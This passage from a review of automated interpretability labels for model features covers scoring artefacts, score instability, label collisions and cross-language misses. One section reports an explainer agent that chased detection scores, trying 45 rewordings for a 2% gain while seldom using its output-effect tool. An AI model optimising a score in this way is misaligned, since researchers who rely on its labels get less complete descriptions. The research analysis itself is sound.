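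The middle-token rule's score of 0.979 is uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens had marks. Chen reconstructed them from the program's code and had to infer which version had been running. If the marks in the silent texts really fell at random positions, the rule would score 0.880, which is about what one would expect, since 3.6 marks among 17 tokens would include the middle one roughly a fifth of the time. The rule would still have a higher average than the stored scorers, but it would beat them on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. The counting rule's 0.969 is the safer figure because it doesn't depend on the positions.

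Other pipelines have similar problems. Neuronpedia's newer runs on Gemma-2-2B use 127-token texts in which the peak can be anywhere. On these runs the middle-token rule drops to 0.552, but the counting rule reaches 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the stored scorers. Chen found only 27 such runs, on 12 features. The current version of Delphi, EleutherAI's scoring library, marks the same position in every silent text. On items that Chen built with Delphi's code, answering yes whenever that position is unmarked scores 0.978. Chen also noticed that Delphi uses the same seed to pick the explainer's examples and the test examples, so the explainer has already seen 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature.

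Simulation has a different weakness, which comes from mixing strongly activating texts with random ones. A pooled correlation rewards a scorer for getting the overall level of each text right, even if it can't tell which token the feature fires on. Chen separates the two contributions:

r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

Here η² is the share of the variation in the real activations that is between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predicted activations. The term r_b is the correlation between the texts' average real and predicted activations, and r_w is the correlation after subtracting each text's average from its activations. A prediction that is constant within each text scores at most η. For 400 neurons from OpenAI's GPT-2 XL release, η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's published simulations scored 0.160.

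OpenAI's files also list each neuron's five most strongly activating texts first. Predicting 1 on every token of the first five texts and 0 elsewhere scores 0.227, although Chen thought of this rule only after looking at the data. GPT-4 never saw the order of the texts, so it can't have used that order. But the result shows that a pooled score of 0.2 doesn't prove that a label identifies the right tokens.

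### Whether scorers use the clues

Chen found little sign that the stored scorers checked the ninth (middle) token, and a language model has no obvious reason to do so. In the runs for the first 50 features in the dictionary, the middle-token clue was wrong on just 16 items for each of three scorers. The scorers accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating texts with no mark in the middle and rejected all five silent texts that had one. But eleven texts are too few to settle much, and the scorers' accuracy on a feature rose somewhat with the accuracy of the counting rule (a rank correlation of about 0.3). The scorers may be responding to the number of marks, or the scorers and the rule may both do better on features that fire sharply.

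Chen tested scorers without the position clue by cutting 64-token windows from ordinary web text so that the peak could fall anywhere. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers instead of generating text. Over 49 features, its average simulation score was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled between features. The best fixed position, chosen after the fact, scored 0.015. About 0.285 of Jev's score came from ranking tokens within a text. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. These labels therefore carry information about where the features fire, and even a small scorer can use it.

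The same features had averaged 0.478 with Jev on Neuronpedia's stored texts, and 44 of the 49 scored lower on the new windows. The clue may not explain all of the drop, because the new windows are also longer and half of them are random text. The order of the features changed less, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.732. Chen's preregistered test didn't show that the clue reorders features, but it covered only one scorer and one dictionary, and Chen warns that it might miss a partial reordering. For now, readers should put little weight on the level of a fuzzing score published on Neuronpedia, and can put somewhat more on how it compares with other features' scores in the same dictionary.

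Training a scorer on such items is riskier. Chen trained a small model on the stored texts of 360 features to predict which tokens a feature fires on, and it scored 0.526 on features it hadn't seen. The same model trained without labels scored 0.438, so most of what it had learned didn't depend on the labels. The model trained with labels scored only 0.193 on the natural windows.

These results come from a single-author preprint. Chen lists an affiliation with Dimension Gate and a New York University email address, and declares no affiliation with or funding from TypeSafe AI, the maker of Jev.

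### Scores that change from one draw to the next

Even with clean items, a score depends on which texts end up in the test. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much. They took about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the scoring procedure at a time. They used four collections of text, five random draws of activating examples, two explainers, and three paraphrases of each label. For each change they asked whether the features kept their relative scores, using the intraclass correlation:

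ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

The numerator is the variance between features, or how much their scores differ consistently across runs. The other term, σ²_within, is how much one feature's score varies when only the procedure changes. An ICC of 1 means changing the procedure makes no difference, and an ICC near 0 means a feature's score in one run doesn't help predict its score in the next. An ICC below 0.5 is usually considered poor, and one of 0.75 or higher good.

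| What changes | Simulation (Pythia / Apertus) | Detection (Pythia / Apertus) | Fuzzing (Pythia / Apertus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

(A ratio of variances can't be negative, but an estimate of one can fall slightly below zero when there is no agreement to find.)

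Rewording a label barely changes its simulation or detection score (bottom row), which is reassuring, although the scorer, Gemini Flash, also wrote the paraphrases. Scores vary much more in the second row, where each draw takes ten texts at random from the 100 that activate the feature most strongly, then produces a new label and a new score. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same label, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, so the texts must account for most of that range. Comparing the wording of labels across draws would take much less compute, but it wouldn't have revealed this variation.

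The average score can be stable across draws even when the scores of individual features are not. Suppose the true scores of 250 features have a standard deviation of 0.05 and each draw adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. The ICC is 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.01), or 0.2. The noise in the average is only 0.10/√250, or about 0.006, so the averages from two draws will be almost identical. But the ten highest-scoring features in each draw are there largely by chance, and the two lists of ten would share about one feature.

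Van der Ben and colleagues measure the overlap of such lists with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features on both lists by the number on either. They then divide the index by its expected value for random lists, which is k/(2N − k) for the top k of N features. With 250 features and lists of ten, the expected value is about 0.02, so identical lists would give a ratio of 49. Between draws, the ratio for simulation and detection was around 1 or lower on both models, which is no better than picking features at random. Between paraphrases on Apertus, it was over 40.

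Over the five Pythia draws, the average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, but the average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. Chance in the choice of texts should mostly cancel out over some 240 features, so something that affected all the features at once probably changed between draws.

Some of the disagreement surely comes from the size of the tests. The detection test used ten activating and ten silent texts, so one changed answer moves a feature's score by 0.05, about as much as the features differed from each other. Paulo and colleagues used 100 texts of each kind, so their scores were probably more stable. Van der Ben and colleagues describe the simulation score as token-level, but the prompt printed in the paper calls for one number per text. If the scores came from that prompt, the result may not apply to token-by-token simulation. Fuzzing scores averaged only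 0.53 to 0.57 on Pythia, barely above chance, whereas Paulo and colleagues got a median of 0.76 on Gemma 2 9B. A test with scores this close to chance is bound to rank features inconsistently, so the low figures for fuzzing may partly reflect this version of the test.

Chen found the same limit when choosing between labels for one feature. With ten natural windows per feature, the best label differed between two halves of the same set of texts for 31% of features in one set and 25% in the other. It differed about as often between the two sets.

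Low agreement between text collections is harder to interpret because it isn't always an error. The label "capital (economics)" might predict its feature well in financial news and badly in a travel guide, where "capital" nearly always means a city. Each score would be correct for its own collection, and the relevant score is the one from the collection that resembles the study's prompts. The choice of collection also determines which features get a score. Of the Pythia features, 258 fired at least once in the Pile, a mixed collection that includes the dictionary's training data, but only 215 did in Wikipedia. Specialised features can't explain all the low agreement, though, because Van der Ben and colleagues also found poor agreement between the Pile and C4, which they regard as similar general collections.

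They then compared these effects with that of the dictionary's design, using three kinds of sparse autoencoder per model. In their detailed breakdown, the design accounts for at most 2% of the variance on Pythia and at most 15% on Apertus. Features don't correspond across designs, so this comparison is rougher than the others. Still, a small difference between the average scores of two dictionaries means little unless both scores came from the same procedure.

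### Labels that fit many features

A label that passes a large, stable test without clues describes its feature correctly, but it may describe a hundred others just as well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this descriptive collision. McCann, an independent researcher, reanalysed 722 features from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand for their *Sparse Feature Circuits* project. They had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features, spread over 18 combinations of layer and component. In their notes, Marks and colleagues recorded differences among these features. One fired in algebra, another in scientific writing and code, and others promoted particular words such as "are".

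McCann also puts a number on how much a label leaves open. If n features out of N share a label, someone who knows only the label still lacks log₂ n bits of information about which one it is. The average over all features is

H = Σ (n/N) · log₂ n

where the sum runs over the different labels. For "plural nouns" alone, log₂ 101 is about 6.7 bits. The average over the whole set was 2.85 bits, which is like having to choose between seven equally likely features.

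These figures describe one unusual set of labels. McCann pools two models, and a feature in Gemma and a feature in Pythia can share a label without anyone confusing them. The most common labels mostly concern grammatical number, where the same few words are bound to recur. (The feature counts given for the two models, 470 and 277, don't add up to 722, even after removing the one duplicate McCann mentions.) McCann expects duplicates to be more common among automated labels but hasn't measured this. Exact duplicates could instead be rarer, since an explainer that writes whole sentences will seldom produce the same one twice. The features would then have differently worded labels that no scorer could tell apart, and these would be harder to count than exact duplicates and no more informative.

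Ordinary detection can't reveal any of this. It uses the label and the record of where the feature fires, and nothing in it refers to the rest of the dictionary. McCann's remedy is a discrimination score, which tests each label against rival features:

S(f) = (1/k) · Σ_g Pr[ J(t⁺, label of f) > J(t⁻, label of f) ]

The sum runs over k rival features g, chosen because they tend to fire on the same texts as f. For each rival, t⁺ is a text on which f fires and g doesn't, and t⁻ is the reverse. J is the scorer's estimate of how likely the feature is to fire on a text, given the label. The score is the share of pairs in which the scorer gives t⁺ a higher estimate than t⁻.

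Suppose an explainer has labelled two features "Texas". One fires on text about the state's sports teams and the other on text about its politics. The estimates in the table are invented, and the first in each cell is for the sports text.

| Only the sports feature fires | Only the politics feature fires | Estimates from "Texas" | Estimates from "Texas sports teams" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Cowboys lost in Arlington | The Texas Senate passed the bill | 0.60, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.05 |
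| Texas Rangers fans filled the stadium | The governor spoke in Austin | 0.95, 0.75 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| The Spurs signed a new guard | Texas voters go to the polls | 0.40, 0.95 | 0.90, 0.05 |
| The Astros are the pride of Texas | Houston's mayor has resigned | 0.95, 0.70 | 0.95, 0.10 |

With the label "Texas", the scorer gets two pairs out of four right, no better than guessing. With "Texas sports teams", it gets all four. Against random web pages, both labels would probably do well.

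McCann proposes this score but doesn't run it, and a few details need settling first. The formula counts a tie as a failure, so a label that fits both features could score far below 0.5 if the scorer gives only yes-or-no answers. Counting each tie as half a success, as is usual for this kind of measure, would fix that. If two features fire on exactly the same texts, there are no pairs to test, and a label can't reasonably be expected to separate them. Features that share a label don't always fire together, so choosing rivals by shared activity can miss the features that cause the confusion.

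Another proposal, which needs no further calls to a scorer, is to divide the detection score by the number of features with the same label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would then shrink to about 0.009. But rewording the label to "nouns in the plural" would restore the 0.95, so the method isn't much use for labels that a language model has worded freely.

A shared label isn't necessarily a fault when comparing graphs. Someone who matches nodes by label wants different features for Texas to count as the same thing, and McCann accepts that a model may represent one concept in several layers for good reason. The sports and politics features could both reasonably count as evidence that a graph contains Texas, but matching them wouldn't show that the model uses the same feature on two prompts.

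### Features of an untrained model

A label can also be accurate and specific to one feature without indicating that the model has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. These weights were either the ones from before training or new draws with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. They used Llama 3.1 70B to write and score labels for 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. On the largest model, Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, and the scores were close to chance.

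This probably happens because even a random network passes on information about which word it received. Such a network can contain a feature that fires only on the word "stop", and the label "the word 'stop'" would be correct. Shuffling labels wouldn't expose the problem, because the score does depend on the label. A graph whose nodes all had such labels would mostly list the words in the prompt. By contrast, a "Texas" feature that fires on the token "Dallas" requires a learned link between the two, which a random network lacks.

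The result has limits, several of which Heap and colleagues point out. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M, and they cite an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues in which scores did separate trained from random one-layer models. They claim only that average scores can fail to show when a dictionary finds more in a trained model than in a random one. They also studied sparse autoencoders, whereas attribution graphs generally use transcoders.

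A simple statistic did bring out a difference. For each feature, Heap and colleagues computed how its activation is spread over distinct tokens:

H = −Σ p_v · log₂ p_v

where p_v is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token v in its top examples. (The choice of base 2 only sets the unit.) A feature that fires on a single token has H = 0, and one that fires equally on eight has H = 3. In the trained models this entropy rose in later layers, while in the random ones it tended to be lower and didn't rise. High entropy isn't a sign of quality in itself, since the noise control had it throughout. But low entropy is a good reason to suspect that a feature with an impressive label is only detecting a word.

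### Running the checks

The shuffled-label check should come first, because it reuses the existing items. Each feature is given another feature's label at random and scored again with the same scorer and items. Detection and fuzzing scores should fall to about 0.5, and simulation scores to about 0. Jev's detection score on 50 of the GPT-2 features fell from 0.803 to 0.504. If the score stays high, it depends on the items rather than the label. A fall is only weak evidence that the original label is good, because a random label is usually about an unrelated topic and even a vague label will beat it.

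The next step is to find the best rule that ignores the explanation for the same items. For fuzzing, the obvious candidates are a mark at each fixed position and the number of marks. For simulation, they are each fixed position and the order of the texts. The candidates should be chosen before seeing any results, since the best of many rules will look good by luck. Chen treats a score as evidence about the label only if the scorer beats the best rule and does no better than that rule when given a shuffled label. The stored GPT-2 fuzzing runs fail this standard, and Jev on the natural windows passes it. After a failure, the items need rebuilding, with windows cut at random offsets and marks that follow the same distribution in both kinds of text. Detection on unmarked texts avoids the problem with marks.

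Repeated draws come after checking that a score depends on the label, since there's little point in measuring the stability of a score that doesn't. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest treating a score with caution if its ICC is below 0.5 or if the overlap of the top lists is less than twice that expected by chance. Their draws change the label and the test texts together. Changing only the texts would show whether the test is too small, which more texts can fix. A study that drops features below a cut-off should also report how many features cross it between draws.

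Testing against rival features takes the most work of these checks. McCann suggests eight rivals with four pairs of texts each, or 64 texts per feature, and finding the rivals requires a record of where every feature in the dictionary fires. It makes sense to reserve this test for labels that a claim depends on and to choose rivals that the claim has to rule out. For the label "Texas", these could be features for Oklahoma and California, but the label doesn't have to distinguish one Texas feature from another.

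## How often labels mislead, and in what ways

A label can pass a clean, large and stable test even if a careful reader would reject it. Measuring how often this happens requires comparing labels with their features by hand. Parkhamchuk and Payne did this in 2026, as part of a mentoring programme for AI safety research, for the first 50 features of a sparse autoencoder for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. They checked each label from Delphi, EleutherAI's library, against a human description of the same feature. A label had to cover most of the feature's activity, fit in one or two short sentences, stay accurate for edge cases and weak activations, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output.

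Nineteen of the 50 labels, or 38%, failed at least one of these criteria. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input for features better understood by their effect on the output. Three were unclear or far too long, and two were false.

Fifty features give only a rough estimate. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, is

[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

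The failure rate among the 50 labels is 38%, with a 95% interval of about 26% to 52%. The definition of failure affects the estimate about as much as sampling error does. The rate falls to 32% if the three labels that are only hard to read are excluded, and to 4%, with an interval of 1% to 13%, if only the two false labels count.

The interval also assumes a random sample, but these were the first 50 features in the list. The order of the list is probably arbitrary, so this may have introduced little bias. But all 50 come from one layer of one sparse autoencoder, and the interval doesn't account for differences between layers, dictionaries or explainers.

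### Five kinds of error

Parkhamchuk and Payne group labels that are too broad with labels that are too narrow, but the two cause opposite mistakes when someone matches nodes by label. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a label that is too broad, "belt", for a feature that responds to the idiom "under someone's belt". A program that compares labels would match this feature with one for clothing.

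A label that is **too narrow** hides matches. Delphi's label for feature 1 in the hand review was "The phrase 'so far'", but according to the human description, the feature also fires on "thus far" and "to date". Someone looking for a feature that means "up to now" could easily overlook it.

Delphi's label for feature 11 describes patterns in the text that activates it, but a human expert found that the feature acts on the output by predicting a next word related to applications. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are of this kind, and report that all the automated methods mislabeled them.

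Some labels give only one meaning for a feature that has several. Puri and colleagues show a feature that reacts strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, and another whose label captures only its main meaning. The missing meaning may be the one that matters on a given prompt. The feature labeled "capital (economics)" in the Dallas graph may be an example.

Finally, a few labels are **plainly false**. Delphi labeled feature 6 as the preposition "on", but the feature responds to nouns related to television. Phrases like "on television" may have led the explainer to pick the wrong word. The label for feature 36 was "short substrings", but the feature fires on tokens ending in "u". Language models often miss spelling patterns when they see only a few examples.

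### Telling the errors apart automatically

A single score can't show which of these errors a label has, so FADE uses four. A language model writes and rates the texts used for scoring.

| Score | What it measures | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether texts written from the label activate the feature more strongly than random texts | The label is imprecise or wrong |
| Responsiveness | Whether natural texts that contain the labelled concept activate the feature more strongly than those that don't | The label doesn't fit, or is much too broad |
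| Purity | Whether the texts with the strongest activations all contain the concept | The feature has other meanings |
| Faithfulness | Whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the concept | The label doesn't describe the feature's effect |

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula. Leaving ties aside, it is

|2 · P(a_c > a_n) − 1|

where a_c is the feature's activation on a text with the concept and a_n its activation on a text without it. A value of 0 means that the two kinds of text activate the feature equally, and 1 means that they separate perfectly. Purity is the average precision, Σ (r_j − r_{j−1}) · p_j, where p_j and r_j are precision and recall when only texts above the j-th activation threshold count as active. Faithfulness is

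max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

where R₀ is the share of continuations that contain the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R_max is the highest share at any of the strengths tried. A feature that suppresses a concept will score badly on this even if its label is right.

The label "belt" has low clarity but high responsiveness and purity. A model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing, which does not activate the feature. But the natural texts that activate the feature contain the word "belt", so the other two scores remain high. A test that uses only natural texts would not detect the problem.

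Puri and colleagues applied the scores to 1,000 features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, using labels from Neuronpedia. For a dictionary of about 16,000 features, the labels averaged 0.43 on clarity, 0.67 on responsiveness and 0.60 on purity. A label scores 0.43 on clarity if texts written from it activate the feature more strongly than random texts in about 72% of pairs. For a dictionary of about 65,000 features, clarity fell to 0.29, while responsiveness and purity fell by only 0.03 and 0.04. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, which makes precise labels harder to write. Better instructions to the explainer helped raise clarity to 0.57 in their own labels for the smaller dictionary.

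They also found that selecting labels by simulation score doesn't remove the problem of several meanings. In a separate set of neurons from Llama 3.1 8B, the 10% with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample, and worse purity.

These averages aren't error rates, since getting one would require a cut-off for each score.

### When more careful labels score lower

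After their hand review, Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent to fix the errors they had found. It could look at weak activations, test hypotheses on new sentences, and amplify or suppress a feature to see how the output changed. They compared its labels with Delphi's and with labels written by interpretability researchers, who could use the same kinds of evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated labels and scored all of them.

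| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Average, including embedding score | Features with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The agent roughly matched the standard pipeline but didn't beat it. The experts did much worse than either, although they wrote their labels to meet the five criteria. For feature 1, their full description with "thus far" and "to date" scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. For feature 11, their description of its effect on the output scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%.

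Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the quality of the dictionary's features may limit how high these scores can go, and call their results weak evidence for this. The low scores for human labels don't seem to support that explanation very strongly. They could also occur because Haiku has trouble applying a label with several qualifications, or because the human labels are less accurate than their authors believed. Scoring the same 27 sets of labels with a stronger model would help to separate these possibilities.

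The comparison shows that a high-scoring label isn't necessarily the most complete one. The agent had a tool for finding effects on the output but rarely used it, because the effects it found didn't raise the scores. On one feature it tried 45 rewordings of a label, seeking a 2% improvement, without investigating the feature further. A researcher who picks labels by detection score may well choose more labels like "The phrase 'so far'".

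### Labels and what features cause

The gap between what activates a unit and what the unit does was already visible in an early audit of OpenAI's neuron labels. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took 300 GPT-2 XL neurons at random from those whose GPT-4 labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. (They count about 1,700 such neurons, more than the figure in OpenAI's summary.)

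One study of 300 neuron labels used a language model to write sentences containing words that fit each label, then checked whether the neuron fired on those words. It also collected text on which the neuron fired and checked whether that text fit the label. Precision was 0.64 and recall 0.50, so the neurons didn't fire on about a third of the words their labels covered, and half of the text that activated them fell outside the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 labels, those with higher simulation scores did no better on the tests (the correlation was −0.1).

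Huang and colleagues then ran causal tests. In one, they used prompts such as "The capital of Canada is", replaced the activations of neurons labelled as being about locations with the same neurons' activations from another prompt, and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. They ran similar tests for numbers, verbs and expressions of time. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing the neurons whose recorded activations best tracked the concept worked much better, so the layers contained useful neurons that selection by label missed.

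These results are mainly of historical interest for attribution graphs, because they concern single neurons, an old model and an early explainer. Huang and colleagues themselves doubted that single neurons were the right unit.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested whether evidence from the output improves labels for dictionary features. They compared three kinds of evidence for the explainer:

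- the texts that activate the feature most strongly, which is the usual method;
- the tokens that the feature's direction promotes or suppresses when projected onto the model's vocabulary;
- the tokens whose scores change most when the researchers amplify the feature on 32 random prompts.

One of their features fires mainly on text about competition in business and finance, and promotes words related to war. It takes both facts to see that the feature is about trade wars, bidding wars and the like. An explainer with only one kind of evidence could reasonably label it "business competition" or "war", and a program that compares labels would probably treat those as different concepts.

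Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each label in two ways. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passes if the first set has the higher average activation. In the output test, the studied model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think" while the researchers amplify the feature. A judge model sees this text and two sets of text from randomly chosen features, and has to pick the set that matches the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

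For 2,080 features from the main stream of activations in Gemma-2-2B, labels from activating texts passed the input test about 57% of the time and the output test about 49% of the time. Suppose that the judge either recognises the right text or guesses. If q is the share it recognises, then

q + (1 − q)/3 = 0.49

and q is only about 0.24. Not every failure is the label's fault, because amplifying a feature doesn't always produce text with a clear theme, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as fairly noisy. Labels from the vocabulary projection did somewhat better on it, at about 57%.

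Combining evidence about a feature's input and output worked best overall. Adding the vocabulary projection to the activating texts raised the pass rate on the input test to about 67%, so evidence about the output can also help describe what activates a feature. Neuronpedia's newer method combines the two kinds of evidence in a similar way.

The team also compared input-based and output-based labels for 100 features by hand, using only labels that had passed both tests. In 41% of cases the two labels were similar. In 23% they described different parts of a coherent meaning, and in another 23% the output-based label was more general. In the remaining 13% the labels had no clear relation. Two labels for the same feature can therefore pass both tests and still differ in wording or even in topic.

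### When the feature is at fault

A label may also be inaccurate because the feature itself is inconsistent. A feature that responds to most but not all harmful requests has no short, accurate label, and "harmful requests" is probably the best label an explainer can give.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured feature sensitivity without using labels. They showed GPT-4.1 mini 15 texts that activate a feature and had it write ten more like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. Sensitivity was 0.5 or below for 82 (6%) of 1,347 features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that had automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9. It was 0.2 or below for 23 of those 82.

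The new texts seem to have been fair tests. Human raters who didn't know where the texts came from judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts.

Tian and colleagues found that most features score well on sensitivity, although Parkhamchuk and Payne cite the work as finding poor sensitivity in most interpretable features. The 6% figure may still be too low for the dictionary as a whole, because the study left out rare features and those that stopped firing when their examples were shortened. These filters removed almost four-fifths of the sampled features, and Tian and colleagues warn that the filters may favour simpler features. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew.

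Sometimes a specific feature fires in place of a more general one. For example, an algebra feature may fire on algebra prompts instead of the mathematics feature. The node labelled "mathematics" would then be missing from the attribution graphs for those prompts, even though the model represents mathematics on all of them.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a visual tool for sorting faults of this kind from faults of the explainer. It collects labels from three explainers and three scores for each label, and helps researchers place the feature in one of five categories:

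- **Well-explained:** the labels capture what the activating texts share.
- **Missed syntax:** the labels omit a pattern in the form of the words, such as a common ending.
- **Missed context:** the labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone.
- **Noisy activation:** the activating texts have no coherent pattern.
- **Incoherent splitting:** two features divide one concept without a clear boundary.

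A new label can fix missed syntax or missed context, but the last two faults require using a different dictionary or leaving the feature out. Incoherent splitting is particularly hard to spot by examining one feature at a time, because each half can look fine on its own.

In a case study, three experts used the tool on a dictionary of 16,384 features. They judged a small set by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest, so any count made this way includes the classifier's errors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that explainers may share the same biases, so agreement between them is also imperfect evidence.

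### The same meaning in another language

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tests whether features with content labels respond to the same content in other words, languages and scripts. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a program can convert one into the other without loss. If a feature responds differently to the two versions of a sentence, the difference can't come from meaning or wording.

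Karne took 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations and prepared each in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence for comparison. Native speakers checked the paraphrases. The model was Gemma-3-27B, with dictionaries of 16,384 features per layer.

The features themselves often respond to the same meaning in different languages. Karne compared the features active on an English sentence with those active on its Russian paraphrase. The two sets had an average Jaccard index of 0.39 across all layers, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences.

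To test the labels, Karne selected features that fired on both a sentence's English original and its Russian paraphrase, and whose Neuronpedia labels described content, such as "political leaders". The miss rate is the share of feature-sentence pairs in which the feature doesn't fire on another version of the same sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
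|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, features missed Serbian, averaged over its two scripts, about four times as often as reworded English. Part of this gap comes from how the features were selected, because every feature had already fired on the English and Russian versions. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts avoids that problem, and it shows a negligible difference at layer 16 but a clear one at layer 53, where the 95% interval for the ratio is 1.23 to 1.48. Karne suggests that Cyrillic Serbian is rarer in the training data, which fits the pattern but hasn't been tested.

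The miss rates mostly describe the features rather than their labels. The calculation uses the labels only to filter for content, and removing that filter barely changes the ratio between the scripts. The label "political leaders" may be an excellent description of what a feature does in English, but it misleads anyone who assumes that the feature does the same in Serbian. A better explainer could add a warning about languages to the label, but this wouldn't make the feature fire in Serbian.

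In other cases the label is already incomplete in English. A feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but missed the Cyrillic one. The label doesn't explain why the feature fired on either version. Karne checked 60 misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels fitted the feature's strongest examples at least partly. But only 58% of the missed sentences contained the labelled concept even partly, so in roughly four cases out of ten the label already didn't fit the sentence before the language changed.

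Another reason not to apply these rates directly to attribution graphs is that Karne recorded only the features active on the last token of each sentence. A graph can include nodes at every token, but in Karne's data a feature that fires on a politician's name in the middle of a sentence counts as a miss if it is inactive on the last token.

### Why there is no single error rate

The table puts the measured rates side by side.

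| Source | Sample | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 300 GPT-2 XL neurons with high simulation scores | The neuron is silent on a word that fits the label | 36% |
| Huang and colleagues | The same neurons | The neuron fires on text that doesn't fit the label | 50% |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | 50 features, layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B | The label fails at least one of five criteria | 38% |
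| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | 2,080 features, all layers of Gemma-2-2B | A judge can't match the label to the feature's effect | 51% (67% by guessing) |
| Tian and colleagues | 1,347 high-scoring features, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B | The feature is silent on at least half of the texts that resemble its examples | 6% |
| Karne | 1,392 feature-sentence pairs, layer 53 of Gemma-3-27B | The feature is silent on an English paraphrase / on Cyrillic Serbian | 7% / 35% |

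Averaging these rates would be meaningless because some are calculated over labels and others over features or single texts. A label can also pass one test and fail another, as "belt" does. None of the rates includes the collisions that McCann describes.

Even for a single feature, whether a label misleads depends on how strictly someone reads it. Huang and colleagues ask whether the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. More than 30% of the OpenAI labels contain the words "related to", which leave unclear what the label covers. Among texts where the feature is inactive, a lenient reader will find fewer that contradict such a label if they take "related to" to mean that the feature may activate on related text, and more if they take it to mean that the feature will.

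The choice of texts also affects how well labels score. In an informal experiment posted on a forum in 2026, labels for 40 features of Gemma 3 27B scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing. The explainer received only the five texts with the strongest activations, and the test used the next ten, some on quite different topics. The sample is small, and the result may reflect this choice of texts as much as the labels, so it shouldn't be used to estimate how often labels fail.

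Some features in a dictionary also appear in graphs more often than others. If 38 of 100 features have bad labels but the other 62 account for nine-tenths of the nodes in a set of graphs, only a tenth of the nodes have bad labels. The features with bad labels could also account for most of the nodes. A pooled claim needs the error rate among the nodes it counts, which a random sample from the dictionary doesn't provide.

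For a comparison between two groups of prompts, the overall rate matters less than whether errors fall evenly on both groups. Several of the errors probably won't:

- **Language and script.** Features miss some languages more than others, and labels may hide this. Puri and colleagues warn that a language model may label an English-only feature with just the concept, but add the name of the language for a similar feature in another one. "Political leaders" and "political leaders in Russian" would then fail to match.
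- **Tasks that depend on the output.** Prompts whose graphs contain more features for planned words, as in rhyming poems, will suffer more from explainers that see only the input.
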